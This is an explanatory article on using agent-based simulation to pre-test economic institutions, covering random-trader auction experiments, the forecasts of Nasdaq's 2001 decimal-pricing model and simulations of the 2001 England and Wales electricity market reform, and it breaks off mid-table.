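# Testing auctions, taxes, pensions and voting rules in agent-based simulation

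## What it means to test an institution in simulation

Agent-based simulation is a way to study the effects of a set of rules by running a computer program in which many separate decision-makers act under those rules. Economists and political scientists have applied it to auctions, electricity markets, tax schedules, pension schemes and voting systems. Often they want to know, before the rules take effect, how people or firms will respond and whether the outcome will be the one the designers intended.

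In economics, an institution is a set of rules, such as an auction format, a tax schedule, a pension scheme or a voting rule. A tax schedule is an institution in this sense, but the tax office that applies it is an organisation. An agent-based model is a program in which each decision-maker, or agent, has its own information and its own rules of behaviour. These rules can be as loose as "seek more income" or as narrow as "cut prices by 5 percent when stock runs too high". The modeller does not write overall results, such as a market price, into the program, because they emerge from the agents' interaction. A designer can use such a model as a sandbox to try out an institution before it comes into force.

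Agent-based modeling is spreading quickly across many fields, according to *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer's (2025) survey of some sixty years of work. Policy-makers in economics and finance have made only modest use of it, while planners of epidemic control rely on it routinely.

A trial run is useful because a bad rule is hard to withdraw once people have arranged their affairs around it, and participants start looking for its weak points as soon as money depends on it. The economist Leigh Tesfatsion wrote *Agent-Based Modeling and Institutional Design* (2010) just after the financial crisis, when reformers wanted to restructure energy, finance, health care and education all at once and critics feared unintended side effects. She thought pre-testing very desirable and exceedingly difficult. Part of the difficulty was that economists simplify their equations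 until they can solve them, and often the first things they drop are the details of the institution they are meant to be studying.

### Tesfatsion's procedure

Her procedure for an institutional study has five steps, which she compares to growing a culture in a dish:

1. Design an experiment around a particular question about the institution.
2. Build a computational world that contains the institution's important features, with agents who stand for its real or expected participants and face the same physical and financial limits.
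3. Set the starting conditions.
4. Let the world run, driven only by what the agents do, with no intervention.
5. Record the outcomes of interest.

The modeller then repeats steps three to five for every starting condition in the design. A later overview, *Agent-Based Computational Economics* (Tesfatsion, 2022), compares this to filling a bucket with water to see whether it leaks.

Two questions guide the search for flaws in an institution. Does it produce efficient, fair and orderly results over time, even when participants try to game it? And under what conditions might it have unintended consequences? Tesfatsion adds a test of the agents themselves. A person should be able to replace any decision-making agent, seeing only what the agent could see and doing only what it could do. This rules out the common cheat of giving agents knowledge that no real participant could have. In a stricter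 version, a person placed among the agents should be unable to tell which of the others are human.

Her own example is the wholesale electricity market design that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission recommended in 2003. Under it, the price at each point of the grid equals the lowest cost of supplying a little more power there. Her group at Iowa State University built a simulated market called AMES, in which generating companies sell, utilities buy and a non-profit operator clears the market over a small test grid. When the group let the generators learn from experience, the generators could fairly easily hold back capacity and push prices up. They could do this even when buyers responded fully to price, but prices rose most when buyers hardly responded at all.

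The runs also had a less expected result. When lines are congested, buyers pay the operator more than the operator passes on to sellers, and this surplus grew in the runs where the market worked worst. Real operators also collect large surpluses of this kind, which in 2008 ranged from $121 million in New England to $2.66 billion in the mid-Atlantic region. These figures support only part of what happened in the simulation, because they do not show that generators were withholding power.

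### Theory, laboratories, records and pilots

Designers still examine rules with methods that predate agent-based models. One is mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. A theorist can prove that an auction is strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. The proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the cases someone has run. Axtell and Farmer describe each run as a small theorem: if agents start in these states and behave in these ways, then after so many interactions they end up in those states. Running the model many times with different random numbers supports a broader claim, but not a universal one.

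Theory often cannot provide an answer for the specific market under consideration. Stock exchanges use double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. For most double auctions, it is hard even to prove that an equilibrium exists, meaning a state in which no participant gains by changing only their own behaviour (Sunder, 2023, *The importance of structural rationality*). Even when theorists find an equilibrium, they may not know whether ordinary participants would reach it.

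Laboratory experiments put real people under the rules and pay them according to how well they do, so they can reveal behaviour that no modeller thought of. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes their drawbacks. The settings have to be simple, time and money limit the number of rounds, and people get bored. The subjects are often new to the task, and their payments may poorly represent the real stakes. Simulated agents can trade for a thousand days, but the modeller has to assume how they behave, and Duffy criticises many modellers for doing so without any evidence about individuals. He proposes using laboratory data to set or check the agents' rules.

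Microsimulation takes a large file of individual records, such as households with their incomes, and applies the new rules to each one. Guy Orcutt and colleagues pioneered it around 1961, and it remains a standard tool for tax policy. It is very good at showing who would gain or lose if everyone behaved exactly as before. In its usual form, it does not model how people react to one another, so it is of little use for questions such as whether a tax credit would lead employers to cut wages.

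That leaves the field pilot, ideally a randomised trial in which chance decides who lives under the new rule. A pilot observes real behaviour with real consequences, and no simulation can match it for measuring the size of an effect in the population it covers. But Squazzoni and Bianchi (2023), in *Exploring Interventions on Social Outcomes with In Silico, Agent-Based Experiments*, list the obstacles: even small pilots cost a lot, it may be unethical to assign some people to worse treatment, and the people in the trial influence those outside it, which makes the comparison less reliable. A pilot also cannot easily test extreme conditions that have not arisen yet. Squazzoni and Bianchi accept that simulation is less empirically realistic and present it mainly as a complement to trials. That seems right, but some institutions, such as a national electricity market, cannot be tried at small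 scale, and for these the practical choice is often between simulation, theory, laboratory experiments and no test at all.

### How simulated people decide

The simplest agents follow fixed rules. They may bid at cost plus ten percent for ever, or draw a price at random.

Other agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In a basic version, often named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, each possible action has a weight, and the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its weight. Whenever the agent uses an action, the program adds the profit to that action's weight. If a generator starts with a weight of 10 on a low offer and 10 on a high one, then tries the high one and earns 5, the weights become 10 and 15, and the chance of another high offer rises from 50 to 60 percent.

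Evolutionary models work on a population of strategies. They copy those that earned more, drop those that earned less, and occasionally combine two or change one at random. The newest kind of agent makes its choices using a large language model, which is given a description of the person it is to play.

The choice among these matters a great deal for Tesfatsion's question about gaming. Agents with fixed rules will never find a loophole, so if they don't exploit an institution, that is only weak evidence that it has none. Learning agents can find loopholes, but only among the actions the modeller allows. Any behavioural rule based on how people acted under the old institution may not hold under the new one.

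### Calibration, validation and counterfactuals

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. Validation means checking the model against data or events not used in the calibration. People often confuse the two, which makes models look better than they are, since a program with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record. Searching through those parameters also takes a lot of computation, because ten trial values per parameter give 1,000 combinations for three parameters and ten billion for ten.

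Tesfatsion divides the work of checking a model into four parts: the starting data, how the agents decide, the fit to the data the modeller used, and the forecast of data the modeller did not use. A model can pass one part and fail another. Wunder, Suri and Watts, in *Empirical agent based models of cooperation in public goods games*, fitted agents to nearly a hundred laboratory games in which over 150 people decided how much to pay into a common pot. A model with just three parameters was extremely good at predicting the average contribution but extremely poor at predicting how contributions spread around that average. A designer who cares about free riders needs to know the spread, and would miss this failure by checking only the average.

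A counterfactual is what would have happened under rules that were not in force. Because nobody can observe one, designers use a model to estimate it, but for the same reason they cannot check the estimate directly. They can only test the model against what did happen, then decide how far to trust its estimates.

### A market of four traders

A small market shows how such a test works. Ana and Ben each want to buy one unit of a good, which Ana values at 10 and Ben at 6. Carla can supply one unit at a cost of 2, and Dan can supply one at a cost of 8. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost; the price only divides that gain between them. The largest possible total gain is 8, when Ana buys from Carla and nobody else trades, since a sale from Dan to Ben would reduce the total by 2.

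These traders have no skill. In each round Ana bids a random price between 0 and 10 and Ben one between 0 and 6, so neither can pay more than the good is worth to them. Carla asks for a random price between 2 and 10 and Dan for one between 8 and 10, so neither sells below cost. The market compares the highest bid with the lowest ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, those two traders trade and leave; otherwise everyone draws new prices. With bids of 7 and 4 and asks of 5 and 9, for example, Ana buys from Carla. Ben and Dan can never agree on a price, and the market has achieved the full possible gain of 8.

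Trading can also fall short of the maximum gain. Ben may outbid Ana and buy from Carla for a gain of 4, after which Ana and Dan will eventually trade for a gain of 2. Or Dan may undercut Carla and sell to Ana, after which Ben buys from Carla. Both routes give a total gain of 6, which is 75 percent of the maximum.

How often does this happen? If Ben bids x, he wins the unit from Carla when Ana's bid is lower, which has probability x/10, and Carla's ask is no higher, which has probability (x − 2)/8. Averaging over Ben's possible bids gives

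$$\int_2^6 \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{x}{10}\cdot\frac{x-2}{8}\,dx = \frac{28}{360}.$$

The same kind of calculation gives a probability of 6/360 for a trade between Ana and Dan and 133/360 for one between Ana and Carla. In 193 of the 360 cases nobody trades and the round repeats. The first trade is therefore the right one with probability 133/167, or about 80 percent, and the expected gain is 0.796 × 8 + 0.204 × 6 = 7.59. Four traders who choose at random thus collect, on average, 94.9 percent of the maximum gain of 8.

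That figure depends on how the traders behave and how the market matches them. If the traders ignore losses and all draw prices between 0 and 10, all four eventually trade and the gain is always 10 + 6 − 2 − 8 = 6. If they avoid losses but the market pairs one buyer with one seller at random in each round, so that a high bid brings no priority, the gain falls between these two figures.

| Traders | Market rule | Share of possible gains |
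|---|---|---|
| Ignore losses | Highest bid meets lowest ask | 75% |
| Never trade at a loss | Random pairs | 90% |
| Never trade at a loss | Highest bid meets lowest ask | 94.9% |

### Gode and Sunder's random traders

The experiment behind this example began in a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder was teaching at Carnegie Mellon University. His students had written their own trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line program that picked a random price, excluding any that would bring a loss. In a market made up entirely of copies of this program, the traders captured around 99 percent of the possible gains, almost the same share as human traders. Sunder recalls that they spent months looking for a mistake and found plenty of bugs, none of which changed the result.

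Gode and Sunder published their experiment in 1993. Duffy describes a market with six simulated buyers and six simulated sellers, prices from 0 to 200, and trading periods of 30 seconds. A parallel group of human subjects had four minutes per period. One version of the program drew prices from the whole range, even if they brought a loss, and the other drew only prices that avoided a loss. On average, the traders without the no-loss limit achieved 78.3 percent of the possible gains, those with it 98.7 percent, and the humans 97.6 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's discipline accounts for nearly all of the efficiency and that human motives and intelligence have a second-order effect at best.

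Later they worked out how much each rule contributes. A market with one buyer, one seller and a single round of random prices captures only 50 percent of the gain on average, because half the time the bid falls short of the ask. Repeated rounds remove this loss, and the loss that remains comes from displacement, as when Ben bought the unit that should have gone to Ana. Suppose one buyer values a unit at 1, a crowd of others values it at some lower figure β, and the highest bid wins. The best bid from a large crowd will be very close to β, so the crowd wins with probability β, and the loss when it does is 1 − β. The expected loss, β(1 − β), is at most one quarter. It is limited because rivals win often only when they value the good nearly as much as the first buyer does. The highest-bid rule alone therefore guarantees at least 75 percent of the gain, and Sunder reports that letting sellers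 compete in the same way raises the floor to 81 percent.

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat reject the conclusion. They argue that the no-loss limit is sensible behaviour that the programmers gave to the traders, not part of the market, because no exchange knows what a good is worth to a buyer or could stop the buyer from overpaying. Gjerstad and Shachat are surely right about this, and the four-trader market supports them, since 15 of the 20 points between the worst and the best result come from avoiding losses and 5 from price priority. They also dispute that prices converge. In their comparison, the typical spread of trade prices within a period (the median standard deviation) was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for a model whose agents learned a little from past bids.

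The rules still matter despite their objection. In the original program, every trade wiped out all standing offers and the traders drew fresh prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed this feature and found that avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient, and that the continuous double auction did better than other sequential ways of trading. Duffy reports that when other researchers made sellers bear a large cost merely for taking part, human traders lost efficiency and random traders lost much more. So the finding holds for a particular family of simple markets, and even there it holds much better for total gains than for prices.

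Random traders have passed at least one test that bears directly on rule-making. In laboratory markets in 1981, price ceilings set above the equilibrium price lowered prices, although textbook theory implies that they should change nothing. Gode and Sunder imposed a similar ceiling on their random traders and got the same drop in prices, along with a loss of efficiency that also appears in the human data. The mechanism can be read from the program. A ceiling removes the top of the range from which traders draw their prices, so the average price falls, and the buyers who value the good most lose some of their room to outbid the rest.

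## Nasdaq's move to decimal prices, 2001

In 2001, American regulators required stock exchanges to quote share prices in cents instead of the fractions of a dollar they had used for generations. Nasdaq had already commissioned an agent-based model of the change, and the model's builders made six forecasts. Several outside researchers measured the results after the rule took effect, so the forecasts can be checked against their measurements.

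### Ticks, spreads and stepping ahead

Nasdaq has no trading floor. On its electronic system, firms called market makers quote a bid, the price at which they will buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which they will sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, which is the main cost of trading for a small investor. If the best bid is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.125, someone who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them loses $12.50.

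The tick size is the smallest increment in which prices can be quoted. On Nasdaq it was an eighth of a dollar until 1997, then a sixteenth (6.25 cents), and from 2001 one cent. The spread between the bid and the ask is normally at least one tick, so a market maker willing to accept a three-cent spread could not quote one when the tick was a sixteenth. Most people in the industry therefore expected a smaller tick to increase competition and save investors money, and spreads had narrowed after the 1997 cut.

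The doubts were about the change's other effects. A small tick makes it cheap to step ahead of someone else's order. Suppose a mutual fund bids $20.00 for 10,000 shares. Markets fill the highest bid first, so a trader who sees the fund's bid can bid one tick more and buy 1,000 shares before the fund gets any. If the price then rises to $20.25, the trader sells at a profit. If it doesn't, the trader sells the shares to the fund at $20.00 and loses one tick per share.

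With a tick of one-sixteenth, the trader pays $20.0625 a share, stands to gain $187.50 and risks $62.50. With a one-cent tick the trader pays $20.01, stands to gain $240 and risks $10. For a tick of *t* and a possible price rise of *R*, the bet breaks even when the probability *p* of the rise satisfies

$$p(R - t) = (1 - p)\,t, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{t}{R}.$$

The figure is 25 percent with a tick of a sixteenth and 4 percent with a tick of a cent, assuming the fund's bid is still there when the trader needs it. The fund misses its shares when the price goes up and gets them when the price goes down, so it has good reason to stop showing its orders. The modellers called strategies like the trader's parasitic, because they beat the best quote by a tick and supply little trading of their own.

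Economists could make these arguments without a computer. The finance scholar Lawrence Harris warned Congress in April 1997 that too small a tick would let front-runners exploit investors who offer to trade. Gibson, Singh and Yerramilli (2003) recount his warning in *The effect of decimalization on the components of the bid-ask spread* and explain why theory could not settle the matter. A narrower spread makes it cheaper to trade on good information, which should encourage people to gather it, but a smaller tick also makes it easier for others to step ahead of their orders, which reduces the profit from gathering it.

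### The BiosGroup model

BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe, worked on the model from about 1998 to 2001. According to CIO Insight's *Case Study* (2003), Nasdaq's president, Alfred Berkeley, first wanted help with a different problem. He feared that share prices no longer reflected earnings and that a crash would hurt the exchange.

Alexander Outkin, one of the builders, describes the model in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*. It simulates trading in a single stock, whose true value is set by a random process outside the market. Each investor receives an estimate of that value with some error in it. Some investors buy when the market price is below their estimate, while others mostly follow the recent trend. Market makers receive these orders and have to set quotes that earn them a profit. They can learn from the flow of orders (a run of buying suggests that the price is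 too low), so they usually know more than any one investor. A separate part of the program applies the exchange's rules, including the tick size, and processes the orders.

Some agents follow strategies that the programmers wrote, while others learn theirs through reinforcement learning or neural networks, which are programs that adjust many internal weights to improve their outputs. When an agent goes bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure selects the kind of strategy that replaces it. The learning agents were meant to find tricks that no real trader had yet discovered, which applies Tesfatsion's question about gaming to a working exchange.

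BiosGroup calibrated the model in two steps, using Nasdaq's audit trail, a confidential record of which market maker took part in each trade. The team first made sure that the simulated trade sizes, volumes and prices had roughly the same distributions as the real ones. Then it fitted the behaviour of individual market makers to their past quotes and trades, reaching a precision of 60 to 70 percent for some simple strategies. Those quotes were all in fractions, so the fit could not show how the same firms would behave when quoting in cents.

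*Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019) shows that when there were many parasites in the simulation, a smaller tick increased the typical distance between the stock's price and its true value. The runs also produced spread clustering, in which a few sizes of spread occur much more often than the rest. Similar clustering in the 1990s had led to accusations that Nasdaq dealers were colluding, but the simulated dealers were not programmed to collude.

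### Six predictions

Outkin gives the team's main predictions as follows:

1. The smaller tick will harm price discovery, the process by which trading brings a stock's price towards what the stock is worth.
2. Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15 to 600 percent.
3. The effect on investors' wealth will be ambiguous. Average wealth fell in the simulation, but not by a statistically significant amount.
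4. Market makers' strategies will go through "phase transitions", meaning abrupt shifts from one way of quoting to another.
5. Spread clustering may become more frequent.
6. Parasitic strategies may become more effective.

Nasdaq switched its stocks to cents between 12 March and 9 April 2001. Outkin concluded that the evidence strongly supported most of the predictions, and the 2019 slides give a score of five out of six. Darley and Outkin (2007) go through the predictions one by one in *Validation*, a chapter of their book on the model. The team was assessing its own predictions, and Outkin's comparison relies mainly on a study by the research department of Nasdaq, which had paid for the model.

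### What happened to trading

Every study found that spreads fell sharply. This was the clearest result, though the subject was missing from the list. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001), a trade magazine's summary of the exchange's report to its regulator, gives the drop over the first weeks. The broadest independent study is *Securities Markets* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. It includes figures from the economist Hendrik Bessembinder. The effective spread in the table is twice the distance between the trade price and the midpoint of the best quotes, so it reflects the prices investors actually paid.

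| Study of Nasdaq stocks | Measure | Before (cents) | After (cents) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, in PLANSPONSOR | Quoted spread | 7.8 | 3.8 | −51% |
| GAO, to November 2004 | Quoted spread | 17.0 | 5.4 | −68% |
| GAO, to November 2004 | Effective spread | 15.7 | 6.5 | −59% |
| Bessembinder, in GAO, to August 2001 | Effective spread | 12.7 | 5.8 | −54% |

The studies cover different stocks and weight them differently, so the levels don't match. GAO's longer period also includes a falling stock market and the growth of electronic trading, both of which may have cut costs even without decimal prices.

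The New York Stock Exchange allows a cleaner comparison because it moved some stocks to cents months before the rest. Gibson and colleagues compared 29 early stocks with 386 that still traded in sixteenths. Quoted spreads were 3.74 cents lower in the early group, and almost all of the difference in what investors actually paid came from the part of the spread that covers processing costs and market makers' profits. The old tick size seems to have let market makers charge more than their costs.

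The number of shares on display fell too. In its 2001 *Request for Comment on the Effects of Decimal Trading in Subpennies*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave an early estimate that the size of Nasdaq quotes had fallen by 68 percent. GAO found that large investors had become less willing to show their orders, partly because other traders could now step ahead of them by offering a price one penny better. These investors split their orders into small lots and traded them through electronic systems. According to one trading-analysis firm, the total cost of an institutional trade in Nasdaq stocks fell from about 25.7 to 14.4 cents a share, although the decline had begun before the switch.

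### Scoring the forecasts

The simulation's forecast about parasitic strategies held up best. Nasdaq's researchers reported more stepping ahead of customers' orders, and institutional investors, who had no stake in the model, told GAO the same. The forecast was right about both the direction of the change and its mechanism. However, Harris had told Congress much the same four years earlier, so the result does not show that the simulation predicted more than an informed expert could.

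The forecast for volume ranged from a 15 percent rise to seven times the previous level. Early figures from Nasdaq were below that range, with volume up by 1 percent and the number of trades up by about 5 percent. A weak market might have hidden a real effect, but the New York figures show little sign of one. In Gibson and colleagues' data, average daily volume fell by about 3 percent in the stocks that switched in January 2001 and by about 4 percent in those that had switched earlier. Outkin's list of confirmed predictions leaves out volume, so volume is presumably the one prediction in six that failed.

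Price discovery is harder to judge. The modellers could measure it exactly because they knew the true value of their stock, but nobody knows the true value of a real one. Outkin calls the supporting evidence strong but indirect. Other evidence is neutral or points the other way. Nasdaq reported steady volatility. Gibson and colleagues looked at the part of the spread that protects market makers against better-informed traders and covers the cost of holding stock. It differed by only 0.03 cents between the two groups, which they read as no net change in informed trading. The regulator later widened the tick for a sample of small companies' shares. If small ticks had been doing serious harm, wider ones should have helped, but a study for the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, found no gain in trading volume and, if anything, some damage to market quality. Small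 companies' shares trade thinly, so this evidence is only suggestive about Nasdaq as a whole.

The other three forecasts could hardly have failed. Almost any outcome would fit a forecast of an ambiguous effect on wealth, and Outkin counts that forecast as confirmed because some types of investor did not benefit. GAO's evidence is less ambiguous. Costs fell for both small and large investors, and the clear losers were the market makers. Between 2000 and 2004, their revenue from Nasdaq and similar stocks fell from $9 billion to $2.5 billion, and the number of firms fell from almost 500 to about 260. Decimals were only one of the causes. Still, the 2019 slides list among the project's results that market makers remain profitable after the change, so this case does little to recommend the model.

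Outkin cites Nasdaq's finding of "significant natural quote clustering" as evidence for the forecast of spread clustering. Quote clustering means that prices bunch at certain figures, usually round ones, whereas the forecast was about the gap between buying and selling prices. The finding also does not show that clustering increased after the switch. BiosGroup had already seen an abrupt shift in strategy in the records of the 1997 cut, so its forecast of another extended a known pattern. Outkin reports "unambiguous support" for a repeat. A trader survey in PLANSPONSOR's *Decimalization Impacts Trading Strategies* found that more than three-quarters of respondents had changed strategy because of decimals, but those changes may have been gradual.

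Two of the model's forecasts were precise enough to count for or against it, and one was right and the other wrong. A third, on price discovery, was precise inside the simulation but almost impossible to test outside it.

### The forecast about spreads

The Nasdaq model is often said to have suggested that a smaller tick could harm price discovery and so widen the spread. Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-Based Modeling*, presents this as an unexpected insight that a spreadsheet would not have produced. By the time the article appeared, Nasdaq had already reported that spreads had halved.

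*Get Real* (2019), a paper on how to judge the realism of market simulators, still cites the claim as a notable success, and *Adding to the Regulator's Toolbox* (2011) repeats the score of five out of six. *Get Real* adds that spreads widened only "under some agent scenarios". That may well be what the runs showed, and it would explain why Outkin's list leaves out the claim. But a result that holds only in some scenarios is of little use to a regulator unless someone can tell beforehand which scenario matches the real market.

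Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004), in *Tick size and spreads*, simulated a Nasdaq whose market makers narrow their quotes when they attract too few orders and widen them when their profits lag behind their rivals'. The model reproduced the fall in spreads after the 1997 tick cut, which the team took as strong proof of its reliability. For the move from sixteenths to cents, it predicted anything from a 2.82 percent rise to a 15.51 percent fall in the average quoted spread. The actual fall was at least three times as large as the largest in that range. The forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong, and its failure shows that a model can reproduce the effect of one tick cut and still misjudge the next.

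### Did the model influence the decision?

On 8 June 2000 the SEC, with encouragement from Congress, ordered the exchanges and Nasdaq to adopt decimal prices and let them choose a common tick of between one and five cents. On 24 July they submitted a plan with a one-cent tick, the smallest the order allowed and the one for which BiosGroup's warnings were most serious, so any argument at Nasdaq for five cents based on the simulation had failed.

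Berkeley told CIO Insight that the model was also "extremely useful to me because it had predictive power", and that it had shown him which management issues to watch and prepare for. That is a fair use for a model that mostly forecast kinds of behaviour rather than amounts. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, later noted that the SEC, which had set the range of ticks, still did not use agent-based models. It quoted Robert Axtell's complaint that the SEC's rule changes typically rest on flimsy or modest statistical evidence, or on none.

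## The new electricity market of England and Wales, 2001

The reform that took effect in England and Wales on 27 March 2001 replaced almost all the rules of the wholesale electricity market at once, whereas BiosGroup had to forecast the effect of changing a single number, Nasdaq's tick. Researchers at London Business School had simulated the new electricity market beforehand and warned that it could raise prices. Wholesale prices fell steeply, but economists disagreed about whether the new rules contributed to the fall.

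### From the Pool to bilateral trade

When the government broke up the state electricity company in 1990, it set up a market called the Pool, through which generating companies had to sell almost all their power. Each morning they named prices for the next day's output. For each half-hour, the grid operator accepted offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply met forecast demand. Every accepted plant received the price of the most expensive accepted offer, a rule called uniform pricing. Generators also received a capacity payment, which rose with the estimated risk of a shortage.

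Suppose buyers need 100 megawatts in some hour. A nuclear station offers 60 and a coal station supplies the other 40, asking £20 per megawatt-hour. The nuclear station can safely ask for nothing, because it will receive £20 anyway. Many nuclear and gas plants did bid zero, which left the coal stations to set the price, and until 1996 two companies, National Power and PowerGen, controlled nearly all of those. Average annual prices rose by 40 percent in the Pool's first four years and stayed well above generating costs, according to Bower (2002), in *Why Did Electricity Prices Fall in England and Wales?*

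In 1998 the regulator, later called Ofgem, proposed to abolish the Pool. Under the New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA), generators deal directly with suppliers, the companies that sell power to homes and businesses. Three and a half hours before delivery, each company tells the grid operator how much it will produce or use. The operator then buys or sells power in a market called the balancing mechanism to keep the system stable. A company that turns out to be short must buy the difference, usually at a high price, and one with a surplus must sell it, usually at a low price.

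Under NETA, sellers are paid the price they asked for, which is called pay-as-bid pricing. Ofgem expected wholesale prices to end up about 13 percent lower, but the pricing rule alone does not imply this. The nuclear station in the example would stop asking for nothing and try to ask for a little under £20, and if it guessed well, buyers would save almost nothing. The regulator had concluded in 1994 that pay-as-bid pricing could raise prices in the longer term.

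### Bower and Bunn's comparison

Bower and Bunn (1999), in *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, simulated the change while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real market. Their agents are generating companies that learn from one day to the next which bids earn the most. The companies bid either once for the whole day or separately for each hour, and receive either a uniform price or their own bid.

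Simulated prices were lowest with daily bids and a uniform price, as in the Pool, and highest with hourly bids and pay-as-bid pricing, as in the proposed reform. Hourly bidding let companies charge more when demand was high and made it easier for them to keep prices up without any agreement. Under pay-as-bid pricing, the nuclear and gas plants had to bid the price they wanted to be paid. Companies with only a few plants tended to bid too high, so the coal stations faced less competition.

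*Designing Electricity Auctions*, a theoretical paper prompted by the same reform, reached the opposite result, that uniform pricing gives higher average prices than pay-as-bid. Evans and Green (2003), in *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*, suggest one possible reason. When companies are tacitly colluding to keep prices high, uniform pricing lets them bid low and still collect the high price, so none of them gains much by undercutting the others. Evidence from other markets did not settle the question either. Bower and Bunn cite two studies of the US Treasury's switch from pay-as-bid to uniform auctions, which found no significant difference in prices, but those auctions had around forty bidders, none of them dominant.

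### Bunn and Oliveira's model

The 1999 model left out the balancing mechanism. A large British electricity company, worried about the reform, prompted a more detailed study early in 2000. Bunn and Oliveira (2001), in *Agent-based simulation*, modelled the whole system of England and Wales, with 80 plants, 24 generating companies and 13 suppliers. The simulation repeated the same winter day 200 times. For each hour, the agents traded first in a forward market and then in the balancing mechanism, for a total of 48 auctions a day. The model has no transmission lines, and no company in it both generates and supplies power, although several real companies did both.

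Agents do not choose prices. They choose mark-ups, which are ratios to an earlier price. In the forward market, a generator multiplies yesterday's price for each hour by its chosen ratio, which can be no higher than 1.15. For each kind of offer it has ten ranges of mark-up to choose from, and it learns as follows:

1. After each day, the agent updates the expected profit of the mark-up it used, giving half the weight to the latest result and half to the old estimate. It does the same for the share of hours in which the market accepted its offer.
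2. It multiplies the two to get an expected reward.
3. It ranks the ten mark-ups by expected reward.
4. It gives the mark-up with rank *r* a score, and plays each mark-up with a probability proportional to its score.

With the published parameters (1,000, 4 and 3), the score is

$$u_r = 1000\left(\frac{4-3}{4}\right)^{r-1},$$

so the scores are 1,000, 250, 62.5 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. The chance of playing the best-ranked mark-up is

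$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots+\tfrac1{4^9}} \approx 0.75.$$

The agent plays the second-ranked mark-up 18.75 percent of the time, the third 4.7 percent, and the other seven about 1.6 percent combined. These probabilities depend only on how the mark-ups rank by expected reward. In Bunn and Oliveira's illustration, the three highest expected rewards are 850, 595 and 588. The agent plays the second mark-up four times as often as the third, although their expected rewards are almost equal. If it chose in proportion to expected reward, it would play its best mark-up only 17 percent of the time.

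The chance that a plant offers its best-ranked choice stays at 75 percent however long the run lasts. Bunn and Oliveira wanted this because agents that keep experimenting can react when the market changes. But each of the 80 plants learns its own mark-ups, so on a typical day about 20 of them offer something other than their best-ranked choice, and the simulated market never quite settles.

### Two hours in twenty-four

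The model puts no upper limit on prices, because each day's are set relative to the previous day's. Suppliers can also raise their bids, to as much as 1.2 times the previous day's price. If generators kept choosing the highest ratio and suppliers kept paying, a price of £20 would pass £500 in 24 days.

On the last simulated day, the forward price was between £14.50 and £29.50 per megawatt-hour in 22 of the 24 hours, while generating costs were between £13 and £16. In the two hours of highest demand, the price was £318 and £509, or 20 and 32 times the cost. Suppliers in the model resell power at a fixed £80, so at £509 they lost more than £400 on each megawatt-hour. Prices jumped when demand passed about 85 percent of available capacity and stayed fairly close to cost when it was below 80 percent.

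Bunn and Oliveira exclude these two hours from the rest of their analysis because, they say, the market had not reached equilibrium in them. The exclusion lowers the average price for the day from about £50 to about £16.70. They describe the remaining prices as consistent with the forward contracts of August 2000, in which off-peak power for the coming winter cost about £22. The average on the last simulated day was a quarter below that forward price. It was closer to the day-ahead price after the switch, which was around £18, although the new market opened in spring and the model simulated a winter day.

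The real market did not produce a lasting surge in peak prices. According to figures from the head of Ofgem, reported by Bower, the price of peak power in private trading fell by 21 percent in the market's first three months, while the price of power supplied round the clock fell by 6 percent. This is a weak test because demand is lower in spring and summer, but the full simulated day would still have been a very poor price forecast.

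The model was better at predicting how the new market would work. In the simulation, the balancing mechanism handled less than 2.5 percent as much power as the forward market, and more than 95 percent of real trade takes place outside it. The simulated price for companies that were short of power was high and erratic, and the real price was often above £100 in the early months. Flexible plants earned more than average in the simulation, and real owners reopened mothballed oil stations to profit from high balancing prices.

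The model was a worse guide to how suppliers would behave. The simulated suppliers earned more per unit when they all contracted for only 85 percent of their expected demand, because this pushed forward prices down, and less when they contracted for 115 percent. Real suppliers bought more than they needed, to avoid a shortfall. The model could not have predicted this, because Bunn and Oliveira fixed the share of demand that suppliers contracted for. They list this share among the choices they would have liked to leave to the agents.

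### Why prices fell

By early 2003 wholesale prices were 40 percent lower than when the regulator first suggested the reform. But much else had changed in the meantime. In 1999 the government had made National Power and PowerGen each sell about 4,000 megawatts of coal plant in return for letting them buy supply businesses, and both then sold more by choice. When NETA began, eight companies owned the coal stations. New gas plants had also added capacity.

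Bower used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to explain year-on-year changes in monthly prices from 1990 to 2002. Prices under the two systems are hard to compare because NETA abolished the capacity payment. When he included that payment in the Pool price, he found that the new rules had no measurable effect on prices. He attributed the fall in prices to the plant sales, the new gas-fired power stations and cheaper imported coal, and called NETA a costly mistake. He estimated that it cost about £1 billion to set up and run, compared with £160 million in fees for the compulsory plant sales.

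Evans and Green studied the share of the price that was margin over generating cost, from April 1996 to September 2002. They ran the analysis with the effect of NETA starting either in April 2001, when trading under the new rules had just begun, or in October 2000, when margins suddenly dropped. The table gives the estimated effect of each factor on the Pool's basic price, which excluded the capacity payment, and its closest equivalent under NETA.

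| Cause of the change (£ per megawatt-hour) | NETA counted from April 2001 | NETA counted from October 2000 |
|---|---|---|
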